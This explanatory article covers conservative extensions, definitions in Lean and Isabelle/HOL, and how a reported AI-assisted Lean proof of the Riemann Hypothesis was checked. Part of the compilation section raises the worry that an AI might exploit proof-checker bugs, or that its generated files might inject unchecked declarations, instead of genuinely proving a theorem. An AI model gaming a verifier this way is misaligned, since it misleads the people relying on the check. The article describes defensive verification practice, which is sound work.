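# What a conservative extension does not guarantee about theorems stated in new vocabulary

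## What is a conservative extension, and why do proof checkers rely on it?

A conservative extension of a formal theory is a larger theory, usually with added vocabulary, that proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. Logicians use the notion to explain why definitions are harmless. Nobody thinks that defining "prime" created new facts about multiplication, and conservativity makes that idea precise. It matters in practice for proof checkers, which are programs that accept a formal proof only if every step follows the rules. A large library of checked mathematics contains thousands of definitions written by many people, and a single bad one could make every theorem built on it worthless.

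### Languages, theories and models

A formal language is a stock of symbols with a grammar. The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, successor (the next number), plus, times and equality, together with logical words such as "not", "and", "for all" and "there is". A sentence is a grammatical statement in which every variable is governed by "for all" or "there is", so it is true or false once the symbols have a meaning. A theory consists of a set of sentences, called its axioms, and all the sentences that can be proved from them by the rules of logic, called its theorems. Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the natural numbers, has a few axioms about zero, successor, plus and times, and the principle of induction.

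A model of a theory is a collection of objects, together with an interpretation of the theory's symbols over those objects, that makes all the axioms true. The natural numbers are a model of Peano arithmetic, but so are some structures that also contain elements larger than every natural number. In first-order logic, "for all" ranges over objects and not over sets of objects. For theories in this logic, Gödel's completeness theorem establishes that a sentence is a theorem exactly when it is true in every model of the theory.

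Now let $T$ be a theory in some base language, and let $T'$ contain $T$ plus new symbols (the new vocabulary) and new axioms. $T'$ is a conservative extension of $T$ if, for every sentence $\varphi$ of the base language,

$$T' \vdash \varphi \quad \text{implies} \quad T \vdash \varphi,$$

where $\vdash$ stands for "proves". Sentences that contain new symbols do not enter into the condition at all.

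If $T$ is consistent, then its conservative extension $T'$ is too. Suppose $T'$ proved a contradiction. It would then prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, which is in the base language. By conservativity, $T$ would also prove 0 = 1, so $T$ would be inconsistent.

### Extensions that pass the test, and some that fail

Add to Peano arithmetic a symbol Even and the axiom

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\mathrm{Even}(x) \leftrightarrow \exists y\; x = y + y\bigr).$$

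This is an explicit definition, an axiom that makes a new term equivalent to a formula of the base language. To see why it is conservative, suppose we replace each occurrence of "Even(…)" in a proof from the larger theory with "there is a $y$ such that … = $y + y$". Logicians call this replacement unfolding when it continues until only base vocabulary remains. The defining axiom becomes a statement of the form "A if and only if A", which needs no axiom, and uses of induction on sentences about evenness become ordinary uses of induction. If the last line of the proof did not mention Even, it stays the same, so the result is a proof of the same sentence in plain arithmetic.

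Adding a new name for an object is also safe if we can already prove that such an object exists. We can prove in arithmetic that there is a prime above 100, so adding a constant $p$ with the axiom "$p$ is a prime above 100" gives no new theorems in the old vocabulary, even though the axiom doesn't specify which prime $p$ is.

Adding a constant and an axiom about it can produce a non-conservative extension if we have not first proved that an object satisfying the axiom exists. For example, the axioms of group theory describe an operation with a neutral element $e$. They do not prove "there are at least two elements", because the one-element group satisfies them all. Adding a constant $c$ and the axiom $c \neq e$ gives a consistent theory that does prove this sentence, even though the sentence is in the base language.

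A more worrying example uses no new vocabulary. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory) is consistent, then so is ZFC together with the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) use this example to show that consistency alone is a weak guarantee. The enlarged theory proves that some number encodes a derivation of a contradiction from ZFC, which is false if ZFC is consistent. They remark that a proof in such a theory would hardly persuade anyone that its conclusion is true. A conservative extension of ZFC cannot prove a falsehood about numbers like this one unless ZFC already proves it.

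Some extensions are conservative for only one class of sentences, so anyone who relies on conservativity has to check which sentences it covers. For example, adding the axiom of choice to ZF (set theory without choice) yields the theorem that every vector space has a basis, which ZF alone does not prove if it is consistent. But adding choice yields no new theorems about the natural numbers. Gödel showed that every model of ZF contains a smaller model with the same natural numbers in which choice holds. If an arithmetical sentence can be proved using choice, it is true in the smaller model, and therefore also in the original. Since this holds for every model of ZF, the sentence is a theorem of ZF by the completeness theorem.

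### Proofs and models as two standards

The definition above concerns proofs and is called proof-theoretic conservativity. The stronger model-theoretic notion requires that every model of $T$ can be expanded to a model of $T'$. An expansion keeps the model's objects and its interpretation of the old symbols, and interprets the new symbols so that the new axioms are true. Adding Even meets this requirement because its definition determines how to interpret it in every model. The one-element group cannot be expanded to satisfy $c \neq e$, because its only element is $e$.

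In first-order logic, the model-theoretic notion implies the proof-theoretic one. If $T$ does not prove a sentence $\varphi$ in the base language, then by completeness $\varphi$ is false in some model of $T$. That model can be expanded to a model of $T'$. The expansion does not change the interpretation of the base language, so $\varphi$ is still false and $T'$ cannot prove it either.

The converse fails, since an extension can be conservative even if some model of the original theory does not expand to a model of the extension. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic a constant $c$ and the infinitely many axioms $c > 0$, $c > 1$, $c > 2$, and so on. Any one proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and we can satisfy those by interpreting $c$ as a large enough natural number, so the extension proves no new theorems in the original language. But the natural numbers do not expand to a model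 of all the axioms, because no natural number exceeds all the others.

### What Lean does with a definition

Lean is a proof checker with a large mathematical library, Mathlib. The part of Lean that users have to trust is its kernel, a comparatively small program. Lean's logic is a type theory, in which every expression has a type. A proposition is itself a type, and a proof of the proposition is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking that an expression has the stated type.

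The kernel keeps a table of names. In *Lean4Lean*, which presents a second checker for Lean written in Lean itself, Carneiro (2024) describes what each kind of declaration adds to that table. For a definition, such as double(n) := n + n, the kernel checks that the right-hand side has the stated type, then records the name, the type and the equation between the name and its value. It can then replace the name with its value when deciding whether two expressions are equal. For an axiom, the kernel records only a name and a type. It can check that the statement is grammatical, but it has no proof to check. A user who declares "false" as an axiom gets no error message and can then prove anything.

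Ordinary Lean mathematics rests on three such axioms. Propositional extensionality makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Quotient soundness makes two elements equal in the quotient by a relation if the relation holds between them. Choice supplies an element of any type known to be nonempty. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so an unexpected fourth is easy to spot.

Conservativity is relative to a base theory, and Lean's is strong. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that Lean's form of type theory, with only two universes (types whose members are themselves types) and the law of excluded middle, can prove the consistency of ZF without using choice. By Gödel's theorem, ZF cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. So a user who adds a harmless definition to Lean is extending a theory that already goes beyond ordinary set theory.

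### Inductive types are not abbreviations

Lean users introduce much of their vocabulary differently, through inductive declarations, which list the ways to build members of a new type. Carneiro gives evenness as an example: zero is even, the successor of an odd number is even, and the successor of an even number is odd. From these three clauses, the kernel generates constants for Even and Odd, constants for the clauses, a recursion principle for each of Even and Odd, and equations that govern how the recursion computes. These are new primitives that can't be unfolded into earlier vocabulary, unlike "even" in arithmetic, which is introduced as an abbreviation.

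Adding such a package can make more statements in the old vocabulary provable. Without inductive types, Lean's type theory would still have its universes, and every type in the lowest universe of data could be read as a finite set. The theory therefore could not prove that some type there has a one-to-one map to itself that misses an element. Declaring the natural numbers makes this statement provable, even though it never mentions them, because the successor function is such a map.

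Later inductive types add less that is new. Carneiro's 2019 analysis of Lean reduces them to a handful of simple types plus one general form, types of well-founded trees. Bresolin and Mamino build on that reduction to determine which sentences of second-order arithmetic (statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers) Lean's type theory proves. Whatever inductive types a user declares, it proves exactly those that ZFC proves with the added assumption of infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that they exist.

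The result depends on how a sentence of arithmetic is translated into each system, and Bresolin and Mamino insist on the conventional translations, which users of each system would recognise. *Conservativity of Type Theory over Higher-order Arithmetic* (van den Berg, 2023) illustrates why such choices matter. It studies weaker, constructive type theories with one level of universes. Strong versions of these theories prove exactly the same higher-order arithmetical formulas as the corresponding arithmetic if a proposition carries no information beyond its truth. If proofs count as data, the type theories prove strictly more second-order formulas, but still the same first-order ones.

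The soundness theorem for Lean is based on the 2019 description of the system. Carneiro warns that the 2019 proof no longer directly applies to Lean 4, which has added features such as nested inductive types and a new equality rule for structures. In 2024 his own formal account of what an inductive declaration should generate was still unfinished. He also reports that the rewrite introduced some soundness bugs into the Lean 4 kernel, whereas users had reported none for Lean 3. The theorem does not rule out such bugs, because it is about the type theory and not the program that implements it.

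### Higher-order logic and the Isabelle paradox

The other large family of proof checkers implements higher-order logic (HOL), where the question of whether definitions are conservative has a full answer. *Safety and Conservativity of Definitions in HOL and Isabelle/HOL* (Kunčar and Popescu, 2018) calls the starting point initial HOL: truth values, an infinite type of individuals, function types, and axioms for equality, infinity and choice. Users extend it by defining a constant with an equation, or by defining a type from a subset of an existing type after proving that the subset has a member. The designers strongly discourage adding any other axioms. Tens of thousands of lines of code translate more convenient definitions into these two forms. As long as the kernel is sound, a bug in that code can make a correct definition fail but cannot introduce a contradiction.

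Isabelle/HOL, a member of this family that engineers have used to verify an operating system kernel, departs from the pattern in one respect. A user may declare a constant for all types at once and define it later, type by type. This is convenient (zero means one thing for real numbers and another for lists), but it opens a gap between the declaration of a symbol and its definition, and other definitions can slip into that gap. Kunčar and Popescu (2017), in *Comprehending Isabelle/HOL’s Consistency*, show what can then go wrong:

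1. Declare a constant $c$, without defining it yet.
2. Define a type $T$ whose members are True and the truth value $c$.
3. Define the truth value $c$ as "$T$ has more than one member".

If $c$ is true, then $T$ contains only True, so it has one member, so $c$ is false. If $c$ is false, then $T$ contains True and False, so it has two members, so $c$ is true. Either way there is a contradiction, from which the system can prove everything. None of the three steps is an axiom. Each looks routine, and a type definition hides the circular dependency between them.

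Kunčar and Popescu found this in an investigation they began in 2014, and the finding set off a long argument among Isabelle's users and developers. The system's creator was puzzled that anyone would want a set-theoretic justification for plain definitions, since they are meant to be abbreviations. But HOL has no expression that can replace a defined type, so a type definition can't be expanded like an abbreviation. The fix, in place since Isabelle2016, tracks dependencies among types and constants together. The system rejects overlapping definitions of the same constant and any chain of dependencies that never ends, such as the one from $T$ to $c$ and back to $T$.

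Kunčar and Popescu proved in 2018 that any collection of constant and type definitions that passes those checks is a conservative extension of initial HOL. Their proof supplies the missing long form by tracing each defined type back to the original type it came from and the condition that picks out its members. HOL defines its natural numbers, for instance, as the smallest set of individuals that contains zero and is closed under successor. "Every natural number has property P" then unfolds to "every individual that belongs to this smallest set has property P", with P itself unfolded in the same way. They proved that this translation turns every theorem stated with defined terms into a theorem without them. Conservativity follows because the translation turns any sentence of initial HOL into a provably equivalent one.

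The restriction to "initial HOL" matters because, as Isabelle's lead developer Wenzel had pointed out, adding an axiom can make the result fail. For example, the axiom that no type has exactly three members is consistent, because in the simplest model of initial HOL every finite type is built from truth values and functions between them, so its size is a power of two. But defining a type with the members 0, 1 and 2 then contradicts the axiom and makes the theory inconsistent, even though the definition follows every rule of the system.

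This example also shows that the two notions of conservativity differ. Pitts proved in 1993 that HOL definitions are model-theoretically conservative over any base theory, for a particular class of standard models. The three-member case does not contradict this result, because the odd axiom has no standard model. Any such model would have to expand to a model of a contradiction. No contradiction can be proved from initial HOL plus that axiom, but a theorem about standard models cannot guarantee that this remains true once a definition is added.

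In *Proof-theoretic Conservative Extension of HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Gengelbach and Weber later extended the guarantee from initial HOL to any theory that consists of definitions, so it holds at each step as a library grows. The plain condition for conservativity fails when a constant is declared before it is defined, because the defining equation is then a sentence of the old language that was not provable before. Their theorem therefore covers only formulas that do not depend on the newly defined symbol.

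Gengelbach and Weber had earlier proved the model-theoretic counterpart on paper, but their proof relied on mistaken assumptions from Kunčar and Popescu's first consistency argument. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach found and corrected the errors when they formalised the construction in HOL4, another proof checker in the HOL family. Gengelbach, Åman Pohjola and Weber then gave a machine-checked proof of model-theoretic conservativity in *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2021). To their knowledge, this was the first mechanised conservativity result for a logic with overloaded definitions. The proof assumes a universe of sets that satisfies the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, because Gödel's theorem rules out constructing one inside HOL.

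In all these versions, the guarantee covers sentences the base language could already express, but it does not ensure that a theorem in the new vocabulary means what its readers think it means.

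## What does the guarantee protect when a theorem is stated in the old vocabulary?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, rather than a paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the archive and no comments. Nobody had read the archive, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

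A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), announced their "full confidence" that the proof is correct. They could do so because the theorem at the end of the archive uses only terms that were already in Mathlib, and conservativity protects theorems stated entirely in the old vocabulary.

### Why readers can skip the new definitions

Suppose a library mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". Its users can then prove "9 is prime", and from that "there is a number $y$ such that $9 = y + y + 1$". The first theorem will mislead readers, but the second is true and doesn't contain the word "prime". The kernel used only the definition of "prime", not the word's usual meaning, so unfolding the definition throughout the proof gives a correct derivation about an odd number.

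The same holds for a proof of 17 million lines. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an explorable map of the archive, identifies two files as containing the whole claim. One defines four propositions, and the other proves them, together with Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis, by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) traces the route through those files. The hard part is proving an upper bound on certain sums over primes, using a chain of about $\sqrt{x}$ theta lifts (a theta lift carries highly symmetric functions on one group to another). Fairly standard analysis then uses the bound to show that the zeta function has no zeros on one side of a line, and a symmetry of the function rules out zeros on the other side.

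Nearly all the exotic vocabulary belongs to the hard part. The archive's definition of a theta lift, for example, may not match what specialists mean by the term, in which case some lemmas have misleading names. But the kernel has checked that those lemmas, under the archive's definitions, lead to the bound and from there to the hypothesis. A faulty definition can stop a proof from compiling, but it cannot make a false conclusion in the old vocabulary provable.

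Unfolding does not remove inductive types, but Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a tool he wrote that rebuilds any inductive declaration from a few basic types, including equality, quotients, pairs and the natural numbers. The tool also proves, as ordinary Lean theorems, that the copy obeys the equations the kernel would have added. Mathlib already has those basic types, so its users should already be able to build anything that an inductive type first appearing in Alpöge's archive would give them.

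### Compilation, replay and the axiom audit

The guarantee assumes that the archive consists only of definitions and proofs, which the checks had to establish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his results within hours. He reports in *RH Lean proof* (Sutherland, 2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. The proof's copies of Mathlib and its dependencies were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered the old definitions that the new theorem relies on.

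Successful compilation doesn't guarantee that the kernel checked every declaration, because a Lean file can run other code while it compiles. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to reading claims that a proof has been checked in Lean, appeared eight days before Alpöge's announcement. It recommends compiling AI-generated Lean in a sandbox because the file could in theory delete the user's files. Such code could also add an entry to Lean's table of names without sending it to the kernel. Replay rules that out by passing every compiled declaration through the kernel again, and the kernel accepted all of them.

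Sutherland also ran checkers that share no code with the official kernel. For this he exported the proof to a single file of about 62 gigabytes. According to the newspaper Mint, the export is inert, so malicious code in the Lean source can't reach the checkers. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted the export in 28 minutes, and con-leche, which Breitner wrote with Claude, accepted it in just over three. A third checker, lean4lean, checked the compiled files one at a time. It stopped at five that exceeded its step limit, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

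So much duplication was a practical response to bugs in proof checkers. Breitner recounts that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, including in the Lean kernel, and people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He has not seen an AI agent try this without being told to. The bugs were real, though, and Lean now comes with four additional kernels in response (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that any collection of declarations it accepts has a model in set theory, provided the set theory itself is consistent. That proof covers the checker's algorithm but not the compiler that turns it into a running program, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, under the name con-ron. A compiler bug would have to occur in both languages to go unnoticed.

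None of these programs would reject a file that assumed the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom, so Sutherland also had Lean list the axioms behind each of the archive's five main theorems. A gap in a proof, which Lean users mark with the word "sorry", would appear in that list too. He found only the three standard axioms.

### Why the comparison ignores the printed text

When the proof appeared, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was 98 or 99 per cent certain it was right. In a newspaper report excerpted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved*, he added that one must be "a little bit careful" that a Lean verification proves what one wants it to prove. A theorem called RiemannHypothesis might not be the statement that Mathlib defines under that name.

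To settle this, volunteers wrote a short file, called the challenge, that imports only Mathlib and contains the five statements with placeholders for the proofs. Two programs, Lean's Comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, then compared the statements in the challenge with the theorems in the archive. Lean translates everything a user types into a kernel term, in which each symbol stands for one definite constant. The programs compared these terms and the definitions of the constants in them, rather than the text.

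The translation fills in details that the text leaves out, so two statements can look alike and differ in meaning. For example, Lean uses the same slash for several kinds of division, and the type of the numbers determines which one applies. With real numbers, `1 / 2` is a half, but with natural numbers it is 0, because natural-number division rounds down. The characters `1 / 2` alone don't show which is meant. In Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, the other side of the equation is a real number, so Lean uses real division.

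Coercions, the conversions that Lean inserts when an expression mixes types, cause a similar problem. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The answer is still 0 if Lean converts the result to an integer after subtracting, but it is −1 if Lean converts the numbers first. Lean normally marks a conversion with an arrow, but users can switch the arrows off, and then both expressions appear as `2 - 3`.

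Names and notation can also mislead a reader. A file can define its own `riemannZeta` inside a namespace (a named part of a library), and within that namespace the short name refers to the new function. A custom notation can make a familiar symbol stand for almost anything. The kernel's term contains the constant's full name and no notation. Lean users relied on checking compiled files before the Riemann proof. SafeVerify, a checking tool in Lean's package index Reservoir, also takes two compiled files as input, rather than source text.

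Four of Alpöge's five theorems use new names for the four propositions that the archive defines. These names are abbreviations that unfold to Mathlib's terms, so the challenge could state all five theorems while importing only Mathlib.

### What Mathlib's statement means

For a complex number $s$ with real part greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

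The sum diverges at $s = 1$ and to the left of it, but exactly one complex-differentiable function agrees with the sum where it converges and extends to every other point of the plane except 1. This function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann Hypothesis is the claim that every other zero has real part ½. Mathlib's version, which Sutherland quotes on his page, amounts to this:

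$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}:\quad \zeta(s) = 0,\;\; \neg\exists n \in \mathbb{N}\;\, s = -2(n+1),\;\; s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac12.$$

The second condition sets aside the trivial zeros. It has $n+1$ where one might expect $n$ because Lean's natural numbers begin at 0.

The third condition looks odd, since the classical zeta function has no value at 1 and so can't be zero there. In Lean, however, a function on the complex numbers has to return something for every complex number. Mathlib builds zeta from a better-behaved function by subtracting terms, one of which is $1/(1-s)$. Lean's convention is that $1/0 = 0$, so this term vanishes at $s = 1$, and the construction yields

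$$\zeta(1) = \frac{\gamma - \log 4\pi}{2} \approx -0.977,$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. The number is a by-product of how the library arranges its definition, and no classical theorem assigns it to zeta.

Since the value at $s = 1$ is not 0, the condition $s \neq 1$ is redundant, but it protects the statement against a different convention. If the construction had produced 0 at this point, the formal "Riemann Hypothesis" without this condition would have been false merely because 1 would have been a zero with real part 1 and not of the form $-2(n+1)$.

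Conservativity does not protect against a misstated theorem. It ensures that if Mathlib's sentence can be proved with Alpöge's definitions, it can also be proved without them, but someone still has to check that the sentence states the Riemann Hypothesis. Xena gives an example of a misstatement that uses only old vocabulary. Someone could write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and all $n \geq 3$. Lean accepts the statement as grammatical, but it is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

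There is a strong case that Mathlib's definition of zeta, which belongs to the old vocabulary, is correct. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the theory of zeta and the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, well before anyone had a proof to present. Mathlib contains a theorem that its zeta equals the sum $\sum_{n \ge 1} n^{-s}$ wherever the real part of $s$ exceeds 1, and another that it is differentiable everywhere except at $s = 1$. Together, these properties determine the function at every point except $s = 1$, which the formal statement of the hypothesis excludes.

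### A test in simpler words

A reader who still distrusts the definition of zeta can ask for a consequence that does not mention it. Sutherland used the proof to derive statements equivalent to the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Maier names one of them, Robin's inequality, which follows when one combines Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalisation. Write $\sigma(n)$ for the sum of the divisors of $n$. Then the inequality is

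$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \log\log n \qquad \text{for all } n > 5040.$$

The inequality fails narrowly at $n = 5040$, because the divisors add up to 19,344 and the right-hand side is about 19,237. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the inequality holds for every larger $n$ if and only if the Riemann Hypothesis is true.

The combined result passed a full Comparator run. Its statement involves whole numbers, divisors, logarithms and Euler's constant, but no complex analysis. Anyone who accepts Robin's theorem on paper can therefore get from the Lean result to the classical Riemann hypothesis without relying on Mathlib's definition of zeta. The derivation also tests that definition, because it is hard to see how a deep fact about divisors could have followed if Mathlib's zeta were some other function whose zeros lie on the critical line for trivial reasons.

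### Which hypothesis, and where the result stands

Alpöge also announced the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a name that covers more than the theorem. A Dirichlet $L$-function is a variant of the zeta sum that weights its terms with a repeating pattern called a character, and it governs primes in arithmetic progressions. The archive contains a proof that, for every Dirichlet character, each zero of the $L$-function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½. The restriction to this strip is standard, because some of these functions have harmless zeros with real part 0.

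Mathematicians often use the same name for a claim about much wider families of functions, such as those attached to elliptic curves. Nobody has checked a proof of that broader claim. The archive also doesn't contain the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which usually refers to the zeta functions of number fields. In the passage of his note quoted in TheZvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote only that he expects the method to extend to that hypothesis with more time.

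After the joint statement, one question remained about the checking of the five theorems. The communities had listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but by Maier's account, the next morning that kernel had replayed every file and had not yet finished its separate run over the whole export. A shorter proof soon made this less important. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewrite of the archive in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that its theorem statements are identical to the originals, and that a day later all six kernels, including the official one, had accepted its export. The rewrite is less than a two-hundredth the length of the original, but the theorems mean the same thing, as one would expect if their meaning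 never depended on the material in between.

Rubinstein's own 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, falls short of a readable proof because it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions and proves none of them outright. Alpöge had spoken of a 250,000-page prose version, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called the figure a joke. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication in a qualifying outlet, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk.

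### Hilbert's real and ideal statements

The idea that we may reason with concepts we don't vouch for, as long as they prove nothing false about the things we do vouch for, goes back to David Hilbert. In the 1920s, he answered critics of infinite sets by separating two kinds of mathematical statement. Real statements concern finite calculations, such as $2 + 3 = 3 + 2$, or the general claim that $a + b = b + a$ for whichever numbers we pick. All other statements are ideal, including any about completed infinities. Hilbert compared them to the points at infinity that geometers add to the plane so that any two lines meet. These points simplify proofs even if nobody believes in them, and Hilbert held that we may use them if they never produce a conflict in the original domain.

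Hilbert hoped to secure this by proving, using only finite methods, that ideal mathematics is consistent. Consistency is enough for general real statements. Suppose an ideal theory proves that every number has some property that we can test by calculation, but the number $n$ lacks it. The theory can reproduce the calculation showing that $n$ lacks the property, so it would prove both that $n$ has the property and that $n$ lacks it, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore proves no false statement of this form.

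This argument applies to the Riemann Hypothesis through Robin's inequality. If the hypothesis were false, then by Robin's theorem there would be some $n > 5040$ for which $\sigma(n)$ is strictly larger than the right-hand side, and a long but finite calculation, carried to enough decimal places, would show it. Lean could check that calculation, but it has also checked a proof that no such $n$ exists, so its logic would be inconsistent.

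A consistent theory can still prove the falsehood "ZFC is inconsistent", as in the earlier example, because that sentence claims that a certain number exists. No finite calculation can refute such a claim, since there is always another number to try. By contrast, a single counterexample refutes a false claim about all numbers.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 blocked Hilbert's plan as he had conceived it, because they showed that ideal methods do prove new real statements. "No number encodes a derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms of Peano arithmetic" is a real statement in Hilbert's sense. Set theory proves it, and Peano arithmetic, if consistent, does not, so set theory is not conservative over arithmetic even for real statements. A consistent theory of this strength also cannot prove its own consistency, which leaves little hope of proving it with the much weaker finite methods that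 Hilbert allowed. Con-leche runs into the same limit, since its proof that the checker is sound has to assume that a strong set theory is consistent. Conservativity means that Alpöge's definitions add no risk to Lean's logic, but confidence in that logic has to come from somewhere else.

### Field's use of conservativeness

In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), Hartry Field uses conservativeness to explain why physicists get true results by using numbers, which he does not believe exist. He argues that mathematics is conservative over claims about the physical world. Let $N$ be a theory only about physical things, $M$ a mathematical theory, and $A$ a conclusion only about physical things. If $N$ and $M$ together imply $A$, then $N$ alone implies $A$. Mathematics shortens the derivation, and it can do this whether or not it is true.

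The answer works only if physics can be stated without numbers. Field showed how to do this for Newton's theory of gravity. Instead of assigning coordinates to points of space-time, he used relations among the points, such as one point lying between two others. He then proved that the usual numerical formulation represents these relations faithfully, so a scientist can translate into numbers, calculate, and translate back.

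Stewart Shapiro objected in 1983 that Field's physical theory is rich enough for Gödel's theorem to apply. Space-time has enough points to encode the natural numbers, so some sentence purely about points can be proved with set theory but not without it. Field's formulation used second-order logic, where "for all" may range over regions of space-time as well as points. In that logic, some sentences are true in every model of a theory but have no proof from it. Adding mathematics to Field's theory is therefore conservative in terms of models but not proofs, a combination that is impossible in first-order logic.

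Field's old vocabulary is also smaller than that of Alpöge's readers. They take Mathlib's complex numbers for granted and treat theta lifts as new. Field treats the complex numbers as new too, so conservativeness gives him no reason to think the Riemann Hypothesis is true.

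## Why does the guarantee stop at theorems that use a newly defined term?

Conservativity covers only sentences in the base language, so it does not apply to a theorem such as "every reachable state of this machine is safe" if "safe" is a newly defined term. If the definition is explicit, however, we can see exactly what the theorem means by replacing "safe" with its definition.

### The elimination theorem

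Let $T$ be a theory and $\delta(x)$ a formula of its base language that expresses a condition on $x$. Let $D$ be the explicit definition of a new predicate $P$:

$$\forall x\,\bigl(P(x) \leftrightarrow \delta(x)\bigr).$$

For any sentence $\varphi$ of the enlarged language, write $\varphi^{\delta}$ for its unfolding, which has $\delta(t)$ wherever $\varphi$ has $P(t)$. The elimination theorem for explicit definitions is

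$$T + D \vdash \varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad T \vdash \varphi^{\delta}.$$

Suppose first that $T$ proves $\varphi^{\delta}$. Then $T + D$ proves $\varphi^{\delta}$ too, because it includes all of $T$'s axioms. By $D$, $P(t)$ and $\delta(t)$ are equivalent for every $t$, so replacing one with the other in a sentence gives an equivalent sentence. Therefore $T + D$ also proves $\varphi$.

If $T + D$ proves $\varphi$, we can unfold every line of the proof, as we did earlier for "Even". The definition $D$ again becomes a truth of logic. Each inference still follows the same rule, because the rules depend on the arrangement of words like "and" and "for all", not on what stands in the place of $P$. The last line is now $\varphi^{\delta}$, so $T$ proves $\varphi^{\delta}$.

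If $\varphi$ does not contain $P$, unfolding leaves it unchanged, and the theorem reduces to the statement that the extension is conservative.

When we unfold a definition, we may have to rename its variables. "Even($x$)" stands for "there is a $y$ such that $x = y + y$". If we unfold "Even($y$)" by simply replacing $x$ with $y$, we get "there is a $y$ such that $y = y + y$", which is true whatever number we started with, because $0 = 0 + 0$. Renaming the inner variable first gives the correct formula, "there is a $z$ such that $y = z + z$". Proof checkers do this automatically.

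Logicians traditionally require two things of a definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls conservativeness and eliminability. A term is eliminable if every formula containing it is provably equivalent to one without it. Explicit definitions meet both requirements, but adding a term with only axioms to constrain it, such as a constant $p$ with the axiom that $p$ is a prime above 100, can be conservative without making the term eliminable.

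Neither requirement depends on the word that the author chose for $P$. That word does not occur in $\varphi^{\delta}$, so we could rename $P$ to "safe", "blue" or "x17" and the same sentences would be provable, apart from the name. The choice of word is also left open by a stronger criterion, which Wenzel proposed in 1997 under the name meta-safety and which Kunčar and Popescu discuss. It requires that whenever the larger theory proves a sentence with new symbols, we can replace those symbols with suitable expressions from the base language and get a theorem of the original theory. If the original theory is true, the sentence then has some true reading in the base language, but it may not be the reading that the word suggests.

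### A machine with ten states

A machine has states numbered 0 to 9, and state 7 is dangerous. The machine starts in state 1 and moves from state $s$ to state $(s + 2) \bmod 10$, the remainder when $s + 2$ is divided by 10. It visits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, then returns to 1.

Let the base theory $T$ be Peano arithmetic, which can express that the machine visits $s$ at some point:

$$s < 10 \;\wedge\; \exists n\,\exists k\;\; 1 + 2n = 10k + s.$$

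Here $n$ is the number of moves. We will write $\mathrm{Reach}(s)$ as shorthand for this formula. The claim that interests the machine's operators is

$$\forall s\,\bigl(\mathrm{Reach}(s) \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(s)\bigr),$$

or "every reachable state is safe". It has no definite content until someone defines "safe".

A strict definition makes $\mathrm{Safe}(s)$ equivalent to $s \neq 7$. The claim then becomes "every reachable state is different from 7". $T$ refutes this, because the machine is in state $1 + 2 \cdot 3 = 7$ after three moves. With the strict definition, we can therefore prove that some reachable state is not safe.

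A loose definition makes $\mathrm{Safe}(s)$ equivalent to $s < 10$. The claim that every reachable state is safe then unfolds to "every reachable state is below 10", which $T$ proves because $s < 10$ is part of the formula for reachability.

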